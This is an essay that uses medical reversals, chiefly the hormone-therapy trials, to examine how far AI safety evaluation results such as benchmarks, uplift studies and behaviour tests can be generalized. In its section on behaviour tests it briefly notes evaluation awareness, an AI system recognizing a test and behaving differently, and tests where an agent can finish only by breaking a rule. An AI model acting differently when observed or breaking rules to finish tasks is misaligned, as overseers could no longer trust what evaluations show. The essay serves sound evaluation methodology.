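# What medical reversals teach about generalizing AI safety evaluation results

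## Medical reversals and AI safety evaluations: the background

A drug trial covers certain patients, a certain dose and a certain length of time, but doctors also have to use its result to make decisions about patients who weren't in the trial. Similarly, companies and governments have to use a safety test of one version of an AI system, in one technical setup, to make decisions about later versions and other uses.

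A *medical reversal* happens when better evidence shows that an established medical practice is no better than what it replaced, or is worse. The best documented examples are hormone therapy at menopause, drugs for irregular heartbeat and tight control of blood sugar. In each case, doctors applied an influential study to people, purposes or settings that it did not cover. Medicine has a longer record of such errors than AI safety testing, which is much younger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for one kind of AI experiment, describes a field with almost no settled standards of good practice.

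### Terms from medical research

A *randomized trial* assigns people to groups by chance, so that researchers can credit a difference in outcome to the treatment. In one such trial, pregnant smokers received either nicotine patches or dummy patches, and the researchers compared how many quit. A *cohort study* follows people who chose their own treatment and compares what happens to them. Two large cohort studies from 1993 found less heart disease among men and women who took vitamin E. But people who take vitamins may well also look after themselves in other ways, and a cohort study can only partly correct for that. In a later large randomized trial, vitamin E gave no protection, as Ioannidis (2005) recounts in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*.

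An *endpoint* is the outcome a study sets out to measure. In the nicotine trial, it was quitting. When the outcome of interest is slow or rare, researchers often use a *proxy measure*, which is easier to measure and stands in for that outcome, as cholesterol does for heart attacks. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint.

The remaining terms concern the size of an effect, and a trial of vitamin A for newborns in Ghana illustrates them. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the trial. Among infants given the vitamin, 24.5 per 1,000 died, compared with 21.8 per 1,000 given a placebo. The *relative risk* is the ratio of the two groups' risks, here 1.12, or 12 percent higher with the vitamin. The *absolute risk* difference is one group's risk minus the other's, here 2.7 extra deaths per 1,000 infants.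 A *confidence interval* is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, here a relative risk of 0.95 to 1.33. So the vitamin might have reduced deaths slightly or increased them by as much as a third, and a large benefit was very unlikely. Researchers call this a *null result*, meaning that the study found no clear effect.

### Benchmarks, uplift studies and behaviour tests

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example several hundred programming problems marked by a computer. It measures what the AI system produces without a human user. An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without an AI system, ideally with access assigned at random. A *behaviour test* puts the system in a constructed situation and records what it tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. For example, testers might give an AI agent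 a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then count how often it breaks the rule.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. It can be a benchmark or an uplift study, and the two may give different results. A system may answer expert questions correctly while a novice who uses it still fails, because the novice asks the wrong thing or cannot spot a bad answer. An uplift study directly measures how well people do with the system's help, but it takes longer because participants have to be recruited, and a newer version of the system may be on sale by the time the results are ready.

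Behaviour tests have a difficulty of their own in *evaluation awareness*, an AI system's recognition that it is probably in a test. A system that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. (Patients know they are in a trial too, but their tumours do not.)

Organizations use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines* records that the research organization RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a developer or regulator plans to act. Many are also ambiguous, because they refer to increasing what people can do without specifying whether those people already have AI help. A finding of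 "no significant uplift" could therefore mean several different things, and a reader has to find out which before asking how far the finding generalizes.

### Four ways in which a study can differ from its use

A study has *internal validity* if its result is true of the people and conditions studied. It has *external validity* if the result also holds for other people, versions of the treatment, measures and settings. The psychologist Donald Campbell introduced both terms in 1957, according to *External Validity*, a review for political scientists (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021). The *target population* is the group of people, systems or uses that somebody has to make a decision about. It can differ from the study in its units (the people), treatments (the version used), outcomes (the measure) or settings. This standard list comes from a 1982 book by Lee Cronbach and a co-author.

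A medical result may weaken or disappear when the patients, treatment, outcome or setting changes. Doctors commonly prescribe sertraline and mirtazapine for depression in older adults, but neither drug beat a placebo in a trial among people with Alzheimer's disease. Herrera-Perez and colleagues suggest that depression may work differently in these patients. The other three examples come from Ioannidis. A clot-dissolving drug helped stroke patients in a 1995 trial, but later evidence showed that the benefit was mostly limited to patients who receive it very early, so giving the same drug some hours later is in effect a different treatment. Inhaled nitric oxide raised blood oxygen in nine patients with severe lung failure, but five randomized trials with 535 patients later found no clinical benefit; the outcome that mattered was survival rather than blood oxygen. In a trial of 395 heart attack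 patients, reopening the artery with a balloon cut deaths and repeat attacks by 58 percent compared with clot-dissolving drugs. In later pooled trials the reduction was nearer 30 percent, and the advantage was mostly limited to specialized centres.

The same four entries work for AI evidence, with some translation:

| What can differ | Medicine | Uplift study | Benchmark or behaviour test |
|---|---|---|---|
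| People | Age, sex, stage of illness | Novices or experts; practised or new AI users | No participants; the sample is a set of questions or staged situations |
| Treatment or system version | Dose, timing | Model version, safeguards, tools | Model version, safeguards, tools |
| Outcome measure | Survival or a blood value | Task score, time taken, quality of the work | Share of correct answers; share of runs with bad behaviour |
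| Setting | Specialist or ordinary hospital | Supervised session or ordinary work | Test environment or real use |

The comparison with medicine fits less well in the last column. The patient and the pill are separate in a drug trial, but in a behaviour test the AI system is both the subject of the study and the thing developers keep changing, so a new release alters two entries at once. A developer can also update an AI service halfway through a study, whereas a pill remains the same chemical from year to year.

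Findley and colleagues add mechanisms and time to the four. They also distinguish two kinds of inference that people often confuse. *Generalizability* concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, while *transportability* concerns inference to a different population, which is usually harder. Most uses of AI safety results depend on transportability, since next year's model was not in the population sampled. Social scientists have had these concepts for decades but seldom apply them. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals and found that about 65 percent mentioned external validity, but very few gave it a dedicated discussion.

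Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, use a lit match to explain why results fail to hold in new settings. The match starts a forest fire only if the leaves are dry, oxygen is present and no rain puts it out. Most causes likewise work as one part of a larger set of conditions, and nobody knows the whole set. Their medical example is Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory. Other respected researchers could not repeat the effect, even with drug shipped from that laboratory, until they travelled to Boston and learned how to make, store and handle the drug, and at what depth and angle to inject it. The original result was true, but it depended on details that its discoverers did not know were important.

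AI results depend on details in much the same way. A system's performance can change with the wording of the instructions, the tools it has and the number of attempts it gets. *Principles and Guidelines* says that reports of uplift studies often leave out the model version, the prompts or the settings.

That document applies the scheme of Shadish, Cook and Campbell to randomized trials of AI. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles. Two are internal and external validity. The others are *construct validity* (whether a score captures the ability in question), *statistical conclusion validity* (whether the numbers are strong enough to support the claim), and *transparency* (whether outsiders can see what the researchers did and repeat it). Strength on one principle does not make up for weakness on another, so a perfectly randomized trial with a badly chosen score still measures the wrong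 thing.

The guidelines keep the older definition of external validity, which is whether a causal relationship holds across persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and apply it to AI studies. Researchers should describe participants' expertise and their experience with AI, because a result from practised users may not hold for beginners. They should use the same model version throughout the study. They should also include a *scope statement*, a sentence that gives the population, task, organization and AI system for which they claim the result and the further evidence that would justify extending the claim.

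These demands rest on one rule, which is that a single study is "informative about a specific configuration" and readers should not take it as evidence about the effects of AI in general. Suppose a trial finds that one model, with its safeguards on, gave no measurable help to undergraduates over two days. Switching the safeguards off, or replacing the undergraduates with graduate students, would create a new configuration that the trial did not test. Readers may still extend the result to a new configuration if they give a reason for thinking that the difference does not matter. Without that allowance, every result might be worthless by the time it appeared, given how quickly developers replace their models.

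The guidelines cover randomized experiments on human outcomes, not benchmarks, so applying them to a behaviour test means reasoning by analogy. They are also new, and nobody has yet shown that studies which follow them turn out better.

### How often reversals occur

Three surveys have counted reversals by reading medical journals article by article. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covered ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Herrera-Perez and colleagues covered later years of that journal, along with *JAMA* and the *Lancet*. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covered three cancer journals.

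| Survey | Reversals | Share of all studies of a medical practice | Share of studies that tested an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, 2001–2010 | 146 | 11% of 1,344 articles | 40% of 363 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2003–2017 | 396 | 13% of 3,017 trials | 24% of 1,644 |
| Haslam and colleagues, 2009–2018 | 64 | 4% of 1,542 trials | 13% of 495 |

The two right-hand columns are based on the same reversals but use different denominators. The percentages differ because most trials test something new, and a practice that nobody has adopted cannot be reversed. The choice of denominator can easily mislead, since it can make reversals look occasional or almost as likely as not. For 2009, *In the Literature* (2013) gives a reversal rate of 46 percent, or 16 of 35 articles on existing practices. *Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019) gives 13 percent for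 the same 16 reversals, out of 124 articles on any practice.

Ioannidis instead started with influential research, taking 49 clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 had reported that a treatment worked. Later and better research contradicted 7 of the 45, found a much weaker or narrower effect for another 7, and confirmed 20. The other 11 had no adequate later study. Of the 34 that were adequately retested, 14 (41 percent) were contradicted or weakened. These 14 included five of the six nonrandomized studies but only nine of the 39 randomized trials.

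None of these percentages is the probability that a particular study is wrong.

The three journal surveys count practices, many of which were never based on a study. Haslam and colleagues found that most of the reversed cancer practices had little published research behind them when doctors adopted them. In such cases, the reversal refutes a plausible idea or a habit rather than an earlier study.

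Selection matters more, because researchers do not pick practices to test at random. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medicine has 1,000 practices and 100 of them are useless. Researchers have some sense of which ones are doubtful, so they run trials on 50 of the useless ones and 45 of the 900 good ones. If every trial gets the right answer, 53 percent of the trials end in a reversal, although only 10 percent of all practices are useless. Journal editors then choose among the trials and may prefer surprising results. Selection could also make the rate too low, if doctors refuse to test the treatments they are surest of. A rough estimate by Bolder shows the risk of using these rates carelessly. One review had rated half of some 3,000 treatments as of unknown effectiveness, and 40 percent of tested practices failed, so she multiplied the two figures to estimate that a fifth of current practice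 will end in reversal. The multiplication works only if untested practices resemble the ones researchers chose to test, and nobody knows whether they do. Bolder herself warns that the frequency is hard to estimate.

The verdicts are also less firm than the word "reversal" suggests. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' reversals include a trial of yearly breast screening from about age 40, which found a relative risk of death from breast cancer of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04. That interval is compatible with both no benefit and a reduction of a third, so the trial did not prove a benefit but was far from disproving one. The reviewers checked their candidates against systematic reviews and dropped 19 that a review had refuted. Of the 396 that remained, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. Ioannidis likewise acknowledges that nothing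 proves the later studies in his own sample were the correct ones.

The reviewers who compiled the surveys worked through every eligible article in their chosen journals, which partly answers the objection that the well-known reversals are hand-picked from thousands of trials. Prasad and colleagues also counted successes, and found that 138 established practices passed when tested and 146 failed. Ioannidis checked whether highly cited studies fared worse than others by matching each with a less cited study of the same design from the same journal and year. Of the 38 less cited studies that had reported a benefit, later research contradicted 2 and weakened 8, which is 26 percent, compared with 31 percent for the highly cited ones. The difference is well within chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a real one.

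Reversals are too common to dismiss as rare exceptions. The objection still has some force, because the well-known cases became well known for being dramatic. They can show how a result fails to carry over, but not how often. None of the counts covers AI evaluations, so quoting "40 percent" about an AI result would itself apply a number to a population that nobody studied.

### False results and true results applied too widely

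These counts include two different kinds of error. In the first, the original finding was probably false. A trial of 200 patients suggested that an antibody called HA-1A almost halved deaths from a severe bacterial blood infection. A trial more than ten times as large found slightly more deaths with the antibody, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same pattern occurred with the sarcoma drug olaratumab. US regulators approved it in 2016 based on a small trial, and thousands of patients received it before the large trial showed no gain in survival in 2019.

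In the other kind of error, the finding was true but people generalized it too far. Zidovudine, an early HIV drug, cut disease progression by 60 percent in the first year among infected people without symptoms, but the benefit was gone after 18 months. Ioannidis says explicitly that the first-year figure was not exaggerated; the mistake was expecting the benefit to last. Most of the cases he classifies as "initially stronger effects" involve a similar limit on how long the effect lasts or where it applies.

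The lung cancer drugs erlotinib and gefitinib show the problem of generalizing across people rather than across time. Regulators approved them for patients with advanced disease after trials showed a small improvement in survival, but several later trials found no improvement. According to Haslam and colleagues, further work showed that the patients who responded were those whose tumours carried particular mutations in the EGFR gene. Other patients got only the cost and side effects. An uplift study could similarly find an average effect close to zero across all participants even though the AI gave substantial help to the few who already knew enough to use it.

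Repeating a study with more people is a good way to catch a false result, but it does not help when a true result is applied to conditions the study did not cover. A second one-year zidovudine trial with ten times the patients would have confirmed the 60 percent figure and made doctors more confident of a lasting benefit that did not exist. Likewise, a developer who runs the same behaviour test 10,000 times instead of 100 gets a narrower confidence interval around the rate of bad behaviour in that test, but is just as uncertain about how the system behaves with real users. Reducing that uncertainty requires evidence about how the test differs from real use.

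Extending a trial's result to other kinds of patients sometimes works. A trial of 409 people with diabetes and advanced kidney damage found that the blood pressure drug captopril slowed the disease, and later research extended the benefit to patients with milder damage and to patients without diabetes. But when the trial was published, a doctor with a non-diabetic patient could not tell from its data whether extending the result would work or fail, as it did with zidovudine.

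## Checking whom and what the study was about: hormone therapy

Doctors began prescribing estrogen in the 1940s to relieve the hot flashes and night sweats of menopause. Estrogen alone greatly raises the risk of cancer in the lining of the uterus, so in the late 1970s doctors began adding a second hormone, a progestin, for women who still had a uterus. Women who had had a hysterectomy could keep taking estrogen alone. Combined therapy and estrogen-only therapy later turned out to have different effects, but people who speak of "hormones" often don't distinguish between them.

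By the 1980s and 1990s many doctors were prescribing hormones for another purpose, to prevent osteoporosis and heart disease. The steering committee of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large US research programme on the health of older women, described this change in comments to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2025. Symptom relief had mainly concerned younger women, but prevention mainly concerned older women, who get these diseases. Medical societies encouraged the use of hormones to prevent heart attacks in women of all ages, even those who already had heart disease. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, according to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, and by 2001–2002 nearly a quarter of American women over 65 were taking hormones.

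### The evidence for heart protection

No randomized trial had shown that hormones prevent heart attacks. The evidence came from studies of women who had decided for themselves whether to take hormones. Barrett-Connor and Bush reviewed these studies in *Estrogen and coronary heart disease in women* (1991) and found that, in most of them, women taking estrogen alone by mouth had about half the risk of a coronary event, such as a heart attack.

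Much of the confidence rested on the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort study that began in 1976 with 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55. The nurses filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use every two years. Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, analysed twenty years of answers from 70,533 postmenopausal nurses with no previous heart disease. Nurses currently taking hormones had a relative risk of 0.61 for major coronary events compared with those who had never taken them (confidence interval 0.52 to 0.71).

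Grodstein and colleagues addressed the obvious objection that women who take hormones may be healthier to begin with. Adjusting for smoking, weight and other risk factors raised the relative risk only from 0.54 to 0.61, and adding diet, exercise, aspirin and vitamins raised it to 0.64. They also noted that all nurses have medical knowledge and access to care, and that the result hardly changed when they looked only at nurses who saw a doctor regularly. They concluded that lifestyle probably did not explain the difference, and their argument was careful and better than most cohort studies could offer.

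A doctor who remembered only the 0.61 would have missed two less encouraging results in the same report. Nurses on combined therapy had 45 percent more strokes than those who had never taken hormones. When the researchers counted heart disease and stroke together, combined therapy showed little benefit (relative risk 0.91, interval 0.75 to 1.11).

Experts disagreed about how far to trust such evidence. Nuovo (1998) called the cardiovascular benefits "well documented" in *Estrogen Therapy and the Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, published in a journal for family doctors. In the same year, Barrett-Connor, who had co-written the 1991 review, and Grady wrote in the *Annual Review of Public Health* that the findings were strong and consistent, but warned that most of the known biases would exaggerate the benefit. They advised against recommending estrogen to all women after menopause until randomized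 trials had confirmed the benefit.

### What the randomized trials found

The first large trial, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS), reported its results in 1998. It compared combined hormone therapy with a placebo in 2,763 women who already had heart disease and whose average age was 67. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), a review, gives a hazard ratio for coronary events of 0.99, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.22. (A hazard ratio is a relative risk that accounts for when events happen as well as how many.) Women on hormones had about 50% more coronary events than the placebo group in the first year, and about a third fewer in the fourth and fifth years. The late improvement is hard to interpret. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but by the fourth year the women on hormones who were most vulnerable to early harm may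 already have had their heart attacks.

The HERS investigators advised against starting hormones to prevent further heart trouble in women with heart disease. The American College of Cardiology's *Heart and Estrogen/Progestin Replacement Study* (2010), a summary of the trial, adds that the net benefit might differ for other patients or purposes. So the trial did not settle whether healthy women should take hormones. Some researchers suspected that the early harm occurred only in women with heart disease.

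The WHI tested combined therapy in mostly healthy women. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who took either the most widely used combined pill in the United States or a placebo. The researchers had planned to run the trial for about eight and a half years, but its safety board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years because breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the harms outweighed the benefits overall.

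| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Cases per 10,000 women per year, hormones against placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 37 against 30 | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 29 against 21 | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 16 against 8 | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 38 against 30 | 8 more |
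| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 10 against 16 | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 10 against 15 | 5 fewer |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | 52 against 53 | no clear difference |

Rossouw and colleagues combined the main outcomes into one index, which counted the first serious event each woman had. Women on hormones had 19 more of these events per 10,000 women each year, or roughly one extra woman in a hundred over the whole trial. That is a small risk for any one woman, but it looks much larger for a pill that millions of healthy women were taking to stay healthy.

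The table gives ordinary intervals, which are not adjusted for the safety board having looked at the data ten times and followed several diseases at once. The researchers also published wider, adjusted intervals. For coronary heart disease, the adjusted interval runs from 0.85 to 1.97, so the trial did not firmly prove that the pill harms the heart. But even this interval excludes the risk of 0.5 or 0.6 that the cohort studies had led people to expect. The evidence against protection was therefore stronger than the evidence for harm, and later data supported this. In the analysis of the full 5.6 years of treatment, the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant, while the increase in breast cancer had become significant.

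The trial also gave no support to the suspicion about women with existing heart disease. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.28 both among the 400 women with a past heart attack or artery operation and among women with no previous heart disease. The first figure is very imprecise (0.64 to 2.56), so the match is partly luck. Still, the pill failed to protect healthy women too, even though people had given a plausible reason why the HERS result would not apply to them.

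The second WHI trial tested estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. The US National Institutes of Health stopped it in 2004, after 6.8 years, because estrogen increased strokes and did not protect the heart, as *Can Biomarkers Identify Women at Increased Stroke Risk?* records. Estrogen also reduced fractures. Heart attacks and breast cancer were somewhat less common with estrogen, but these differences could have been due to chance. With longer follow-up, the reduction in breast cancer became statistically significant, while the increase with the combined pill persisted, so two treatments that most people called by the same name had opposite effects on breast cancer.

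### Where readers went beyond the trials

Rossouw and colleagues concluded that women should not start or continue this pill to prevent heart disease. Many doctors and patients concluded, much more broadly, that hormones are too dangerous to take at menopause. Reaching that broader conclusion from the trial result takes three separate steps, and the evidence for each is different.

The first step extends the trial's results from prevention to symptom relief. The researchers state that the trial did not address the short-term risks and benefits of hormones for menopausal symptoms. Their index of harms and benefits included heart disease, stroke, cancers, clots in the lung, hip fractures and deaths, but not hot flashes or loss of sleep. It covers most of what matters to a woman without symptoms who takes the pill only to avoid disease, but it omits the main benefit for a woman who wakes up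 soaked several times a night. She can use the trial's figures on harm, but she needs evidence from other studies on symptom relief before she can say whether the harms outweigh it. She may also want the pill for two years rather than for decades.

A quarter of the 8,833 women in their fifties in the WHI's two trials reported moderate or severe menopausal symptoms. But women could join only after a month on placebo, and those already taking hormones had to stop for three months, which may have discouraged the women with the worst symptoms from joining.

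Generalizing from older to younger women is more complicated, because the trial did include younger women. A third of the participants were in their fifties, and the average age was 63. Rossouw and colleagues found no sign that the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke or breast cancer depended on age, and wrote that the results were "likely to be generally applicable to healthy women in this age range". This was reasonable for relative risk, but the number of extra cases per 10,000 women does depend on age. Heart disease is much rarer at 52 than at 72, so the same hazard ratio produces fewer extra heart attacks in younger women. The WHI's designers had seen that a lot depended on age. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* quotes a passage from the design paper that explicitly presents equal relative benefit at all ages as an assumption, using the word "if".

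The last step goes from one pill to all hormone products. Rossouw and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to lower doses, other hormones or skin patches, and that they could not separate the effects of estrogen from those of progestin. The FDA nevertheless put its strongest warning on the whole class, including low-dose vaginal estrogen, which acts locally. This step had the least support of the three, and within two years the estrogen-only trial had provided a direct counterexample. However, the WHI steering committee notes that no trial of similar size and quality has tested patches or newer hormones in healthy women, so nobody knows whether their long-term effects are better, worse or the same.

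### Why the nurses' data and the trial disagreed

The usual explanation for the cohort studies' error, that healthier women chose hormones, is only partly right. The Nurses' Health Study found 45 percent more strokes with combined therapy, and the WHI trial found 41 percent more. If the nurses on hormones had simply been healthier, they should have had fewer strokes as well as fewer heart attacks. So part of the explanation has to be something that affected heart disease in particular.

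In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial. The earlier analysis had compared women who were taking hormones with women who never had. A trial compares women who *start* with women who do not, and follows both groups from that moment. Hernán and colleagues therefore treated the cohort as a series of small trials. In each one, they took the women who would have been eligible at that time and compared what later happened to those who started combined therapy and those who did not.

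A study of women who are starting hormones can give a different result from a study of women who already take them. If hormones cause heart attacks in some vulnerable women during the first year, a trial will count those heart attacks because it follows women from the start of treatment. A study of current users will miss many of them, because most of its women had already taken hormones for years and got through the first year unharmed. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* gives this as the main reason the cohort studies and the trials appear to contradict each other.

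The nurses' questionnaires made the problem worse because Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by what she reported at the start of a two-year period. A nurse who began taking hormones a month after returning her questionnaire, and had a heart attack before the next one, would have counted as a non-user. They acknowledged that they had little ability to assess the first months of use.

Hernán and colleagues made each comparison in two ways. In the first, they kept every woman in her original group, as trial researchers normally do, even if she later stopped or started hormones. In the second, they adjusted for such changes.

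| Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease | By what women began with (95% interval) | Adjusted for later changes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) | 1.61 (0.97–2.66) |
| Entire follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) | 0.98 (0.66–1.49) |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) | 0.54 (0.19–1.51) |
| More than 10 years after menopause | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) | 1.20 (0.78–1.84) |

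Grodstein and colleagues reported a relative risk of 0.64 for nurses on combined therapy. The re-analysis showed no overall protection, and the raised risk in the first two years was similar to that in the trials. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and in length of follow-up could explain most of the conflict. The nurses had mostly started hormones sooner after menopause than the women in the trial, and a longer follow-up averages the early harm over more years.

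Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of these figures proves harm or benefit by itself. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result before they began, which makes it easier to find the right analysis. Even so, the re-analysis is a reason not to conclude simply that cohort studies are unreliable. The nurses' data were good enough to give roughly the right answer about starting hormones, but the original analysis studied women who were already taking them, and doctors used it to advise women who were thinking of starting.

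### The timing hypothesis

The last two rows of the table support the *timing hypothesis*. Estrogen may help keep a woman's arteries healthy if she starts it around menopause, before fatty deposits form in them, but may do nothing or cause harm once the deposits are there. Researchers developed the idea, partly from experiments with monkeys, to explain why the cohort studies and the trials had conflicting results.

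The hypothesis contains two claims that people tend to treat as one. The first is that starting hormones early carries little risk to the heart, and the second is that starting early and continuing for many years prevents heart disease. Some supporters consider both established. *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* says that randomized trials have confirmed both the safety and the benefit of hormones in recently menopausal women under 60.

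The evidence for a benefit is suggestive. In the WHI's estrogen-only trial, women in their fifties did significantly better than older women on heart attacks and deaths from all causes. FactCheck.org's *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (2025) describes a 2015 review by Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of trials. Across all the trials, hormones did not protect the heart, but among women who started within ten years of menopause, coronary heart disease was 48 percent lower and deaths were 30 percent lower. That result is statistically significant only if the review includes a Danish trial of about 1,000 women, which had no placebo and in which everyone knew who was taking hormones. The reviewers said the result was not an adequate basis for recommending hormones to prevent heart disease.

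Two smaller trials tested the mechanism more directly by measuring women's arteries. One, from 2014, used a lower dose of estrogen and found no effect on the build-up of deposits after four years. In the other, a 2016 trial of about 650 women, hormones appeared to slow the thickening of an artery in the neck among those within six years of menopause, but had no effect on two other measures of artery disease. The difference in thickness was slight, thickness is a proxy measure, and the women's arteries were within the normal range.

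The WHI steering committee accepts the first claim in a limited form. Younger women in its trials had low absolute risks, and the committee considers this enough reason to allow them short-term use for symptoms. It denies that the trials showed anything more. In the combined-therapy trial, the relative risk of heart disease did not differ significantly by age. Neither did most of the other relative risks in the two trials. Breast cancer increased among younger women too. After 20 years, women who were under 60 when they joined the combined-therapy group had 36 percent more breast cancer than those on placebo (interval 9 to 69 percent).

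The committee calls the second claim untested. Women in the WHI took hormones for five to seven years. Nobody has randomly assigned women to start at 50 and continue to 70, and the committee thinks such a trial is not feasible. Cohort studies include women who took hormones for decades, but these women differ from non-users in their health and habits, and those who became ill may well have stopped taking them.

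The committee's argument about relative risks also has a weakness. Finding that the relative risk did not differ significantly by age doesn't show that it was the same at every age. Few women in their fifties have heart attacks, so even a trial of this size could miss a real difference between age groups. The timing hypothesis could therefore still be right about the heart. But that possibility is not evidence for the hypothesis, and a doctor who prescribed hormones to prevent heart disease on this basis would be relying on something the trials merely failed to rule out.

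### The prevention claims of November 2025

After 2002, many people applied a result about prevention to women who wanted relief from symptoms. In November 2025, US health officials made the opposite error by presenting hormones as a way to prevent disease when they announced the removal of most of the warnings on hormone products. Many specialists agreed at least in part with removing the warnings, which had discouraged women with severe symptoms from taking a treatment that works. But a press release from HHS, the US health department, also said that women may reduce their risk of cardiovascular diseases "by as much as 50%" and of Alzheimer's disease by 35 percent. No major medical guideline recommends hormones for either purpose.

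On the same day, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and three colleagues set out the case in a medical journal article, *Updated Labeling for Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Makary, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They credit hormone therapy with a 25 to 50 percent reduction in fatal cardiovascular events, citing the 1991 review by Barrett-Connor and Bush. That review summarized studies of women who had chosen to take estrogen alone, and it appeared before HERS and before the WHI trials, which were run to find out whether this reduction was real.

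The outcome also changed from source to source. Barrett-Connor and Bush gave the figure of around 50 percent for coronary events. Makary and colleagues wrote of fatal cardiovascular events, HHS's fact sheet, *FDA Initiates Removal of Black Box Warnings from Menopausal Hormone Replacement Therapy*, referred to heart attacks, and the press release referred to cardiovascular diseases in general. "Cardiovascular diseases" includes strokes, which both WHI trials found that hormones increased in the women they studied. The treatment also broadened, from estrogen alone to hormone therapy of any kind. Two consecutive sentences in the journal article conflict. The first says that hormones relieve symptoms in women aged 50 to 59 without significantly affecting cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries, and the second gives the reduction of 25 to 50 percent.

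The 35 percent comes from a study of a single retirement community in California. *Estrogen replacement therapy and risk of Alzheimer disease* (Paganini-Hill and Henderson, 1996) reports a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Of the 8,877 women surveyed in the community, 3,760 had died by 1995. The researchers found 248 whose death certificates mentioned Alzheimer's disease or another dementia likely to be Alzheimer's, and matched each with five women of about the same age who had died in the same year. The women with dementia were less likely to have reported using estrogen. The odds ratio, which is close to a relative risk when a disease is fairly uncommon, was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.88.

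Paganini-Hill and Henderson concluded only that estrogen "may be useful" for preventing or delaying Alzheimer's disease. Death certificates often omit dementia, and women in its early stages may stop taking hormones or forget that they ever took them. Later evidence did not support the finding. FactCheck.org reports that three case-control studies from the past six years, each with at least 60,000 participants, found a somewhat higher risk of Alzheimer's among hormone users. Four randomized trials in recently menopausal women found no effect on thinking or memory. In women 65 or older, the WHI's combined pill doubled the risk of probable dementia. Paganini-Hill later worked on a study of very old residents of the same community, which found more dementia among women who had used hormones (Kawas, Corrada and Paganini-Hill, 2009, in *Estrogen therapy*).

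Makary and colleagues were right that the average WHI participant was 63, that most women who seek treatment for symptoms are younger, and that the trials tested only one type and dose of each hormone. But they applied these limits selectively. They attribute the extra breast cancers in the trial to its progestin, which is less common today, and say that current products do not appear to carry the same risk. Some cohort studies do suggest this, but no randomized trial has compared progestins for breast cancer. Any doubt about applying the WHI result to newer products also applies to a 1991 estimate based on older ones.

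### Questions to ask about an AI result

The hormone case suggests starting with the decision a study was designed to inform. For example, a developer might run an uplift study with 200 students to learn whether releasing a model would help untrained people carry out a dangerous laboratory task, and find no clear gain. A university might then cite the study as evidence that AI is useless for teaching laboratory skills. But the study may not have recorded whether students learned faster or made fewer minor mistakes, just as the WHI index left out hot flashes. Before reusing a verdict such as "no meaningful uplift" or "the risks outweigh the benefits", a reader should find out which outcomes it was based on and whether the new decision depends on one that nobody measured.

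It also matters how many participants resembled the people the decision is about. A study that "included experts" may have had only twelve, and if the researchers report that experience made no significant difference, twelve people were probably too few to reveal one. The combined-therapy trial had more than 5,500 women in their fifties and still left their heart risk in dispute.

Evaluators may be less used to asking whether participants were just starting to use the system or had already been using it for some time. A survey of active customers about how much an AI system helps them covers people who found it helpful enough to keep and leaves out those who gave up after a week. The result may be accurate for current customers and still mislead an organization about to give the system to all its staff. For dangerous uses, the bias can run the other way, because a two-day study of beginners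 may understate what a determined person could do after months of practice.

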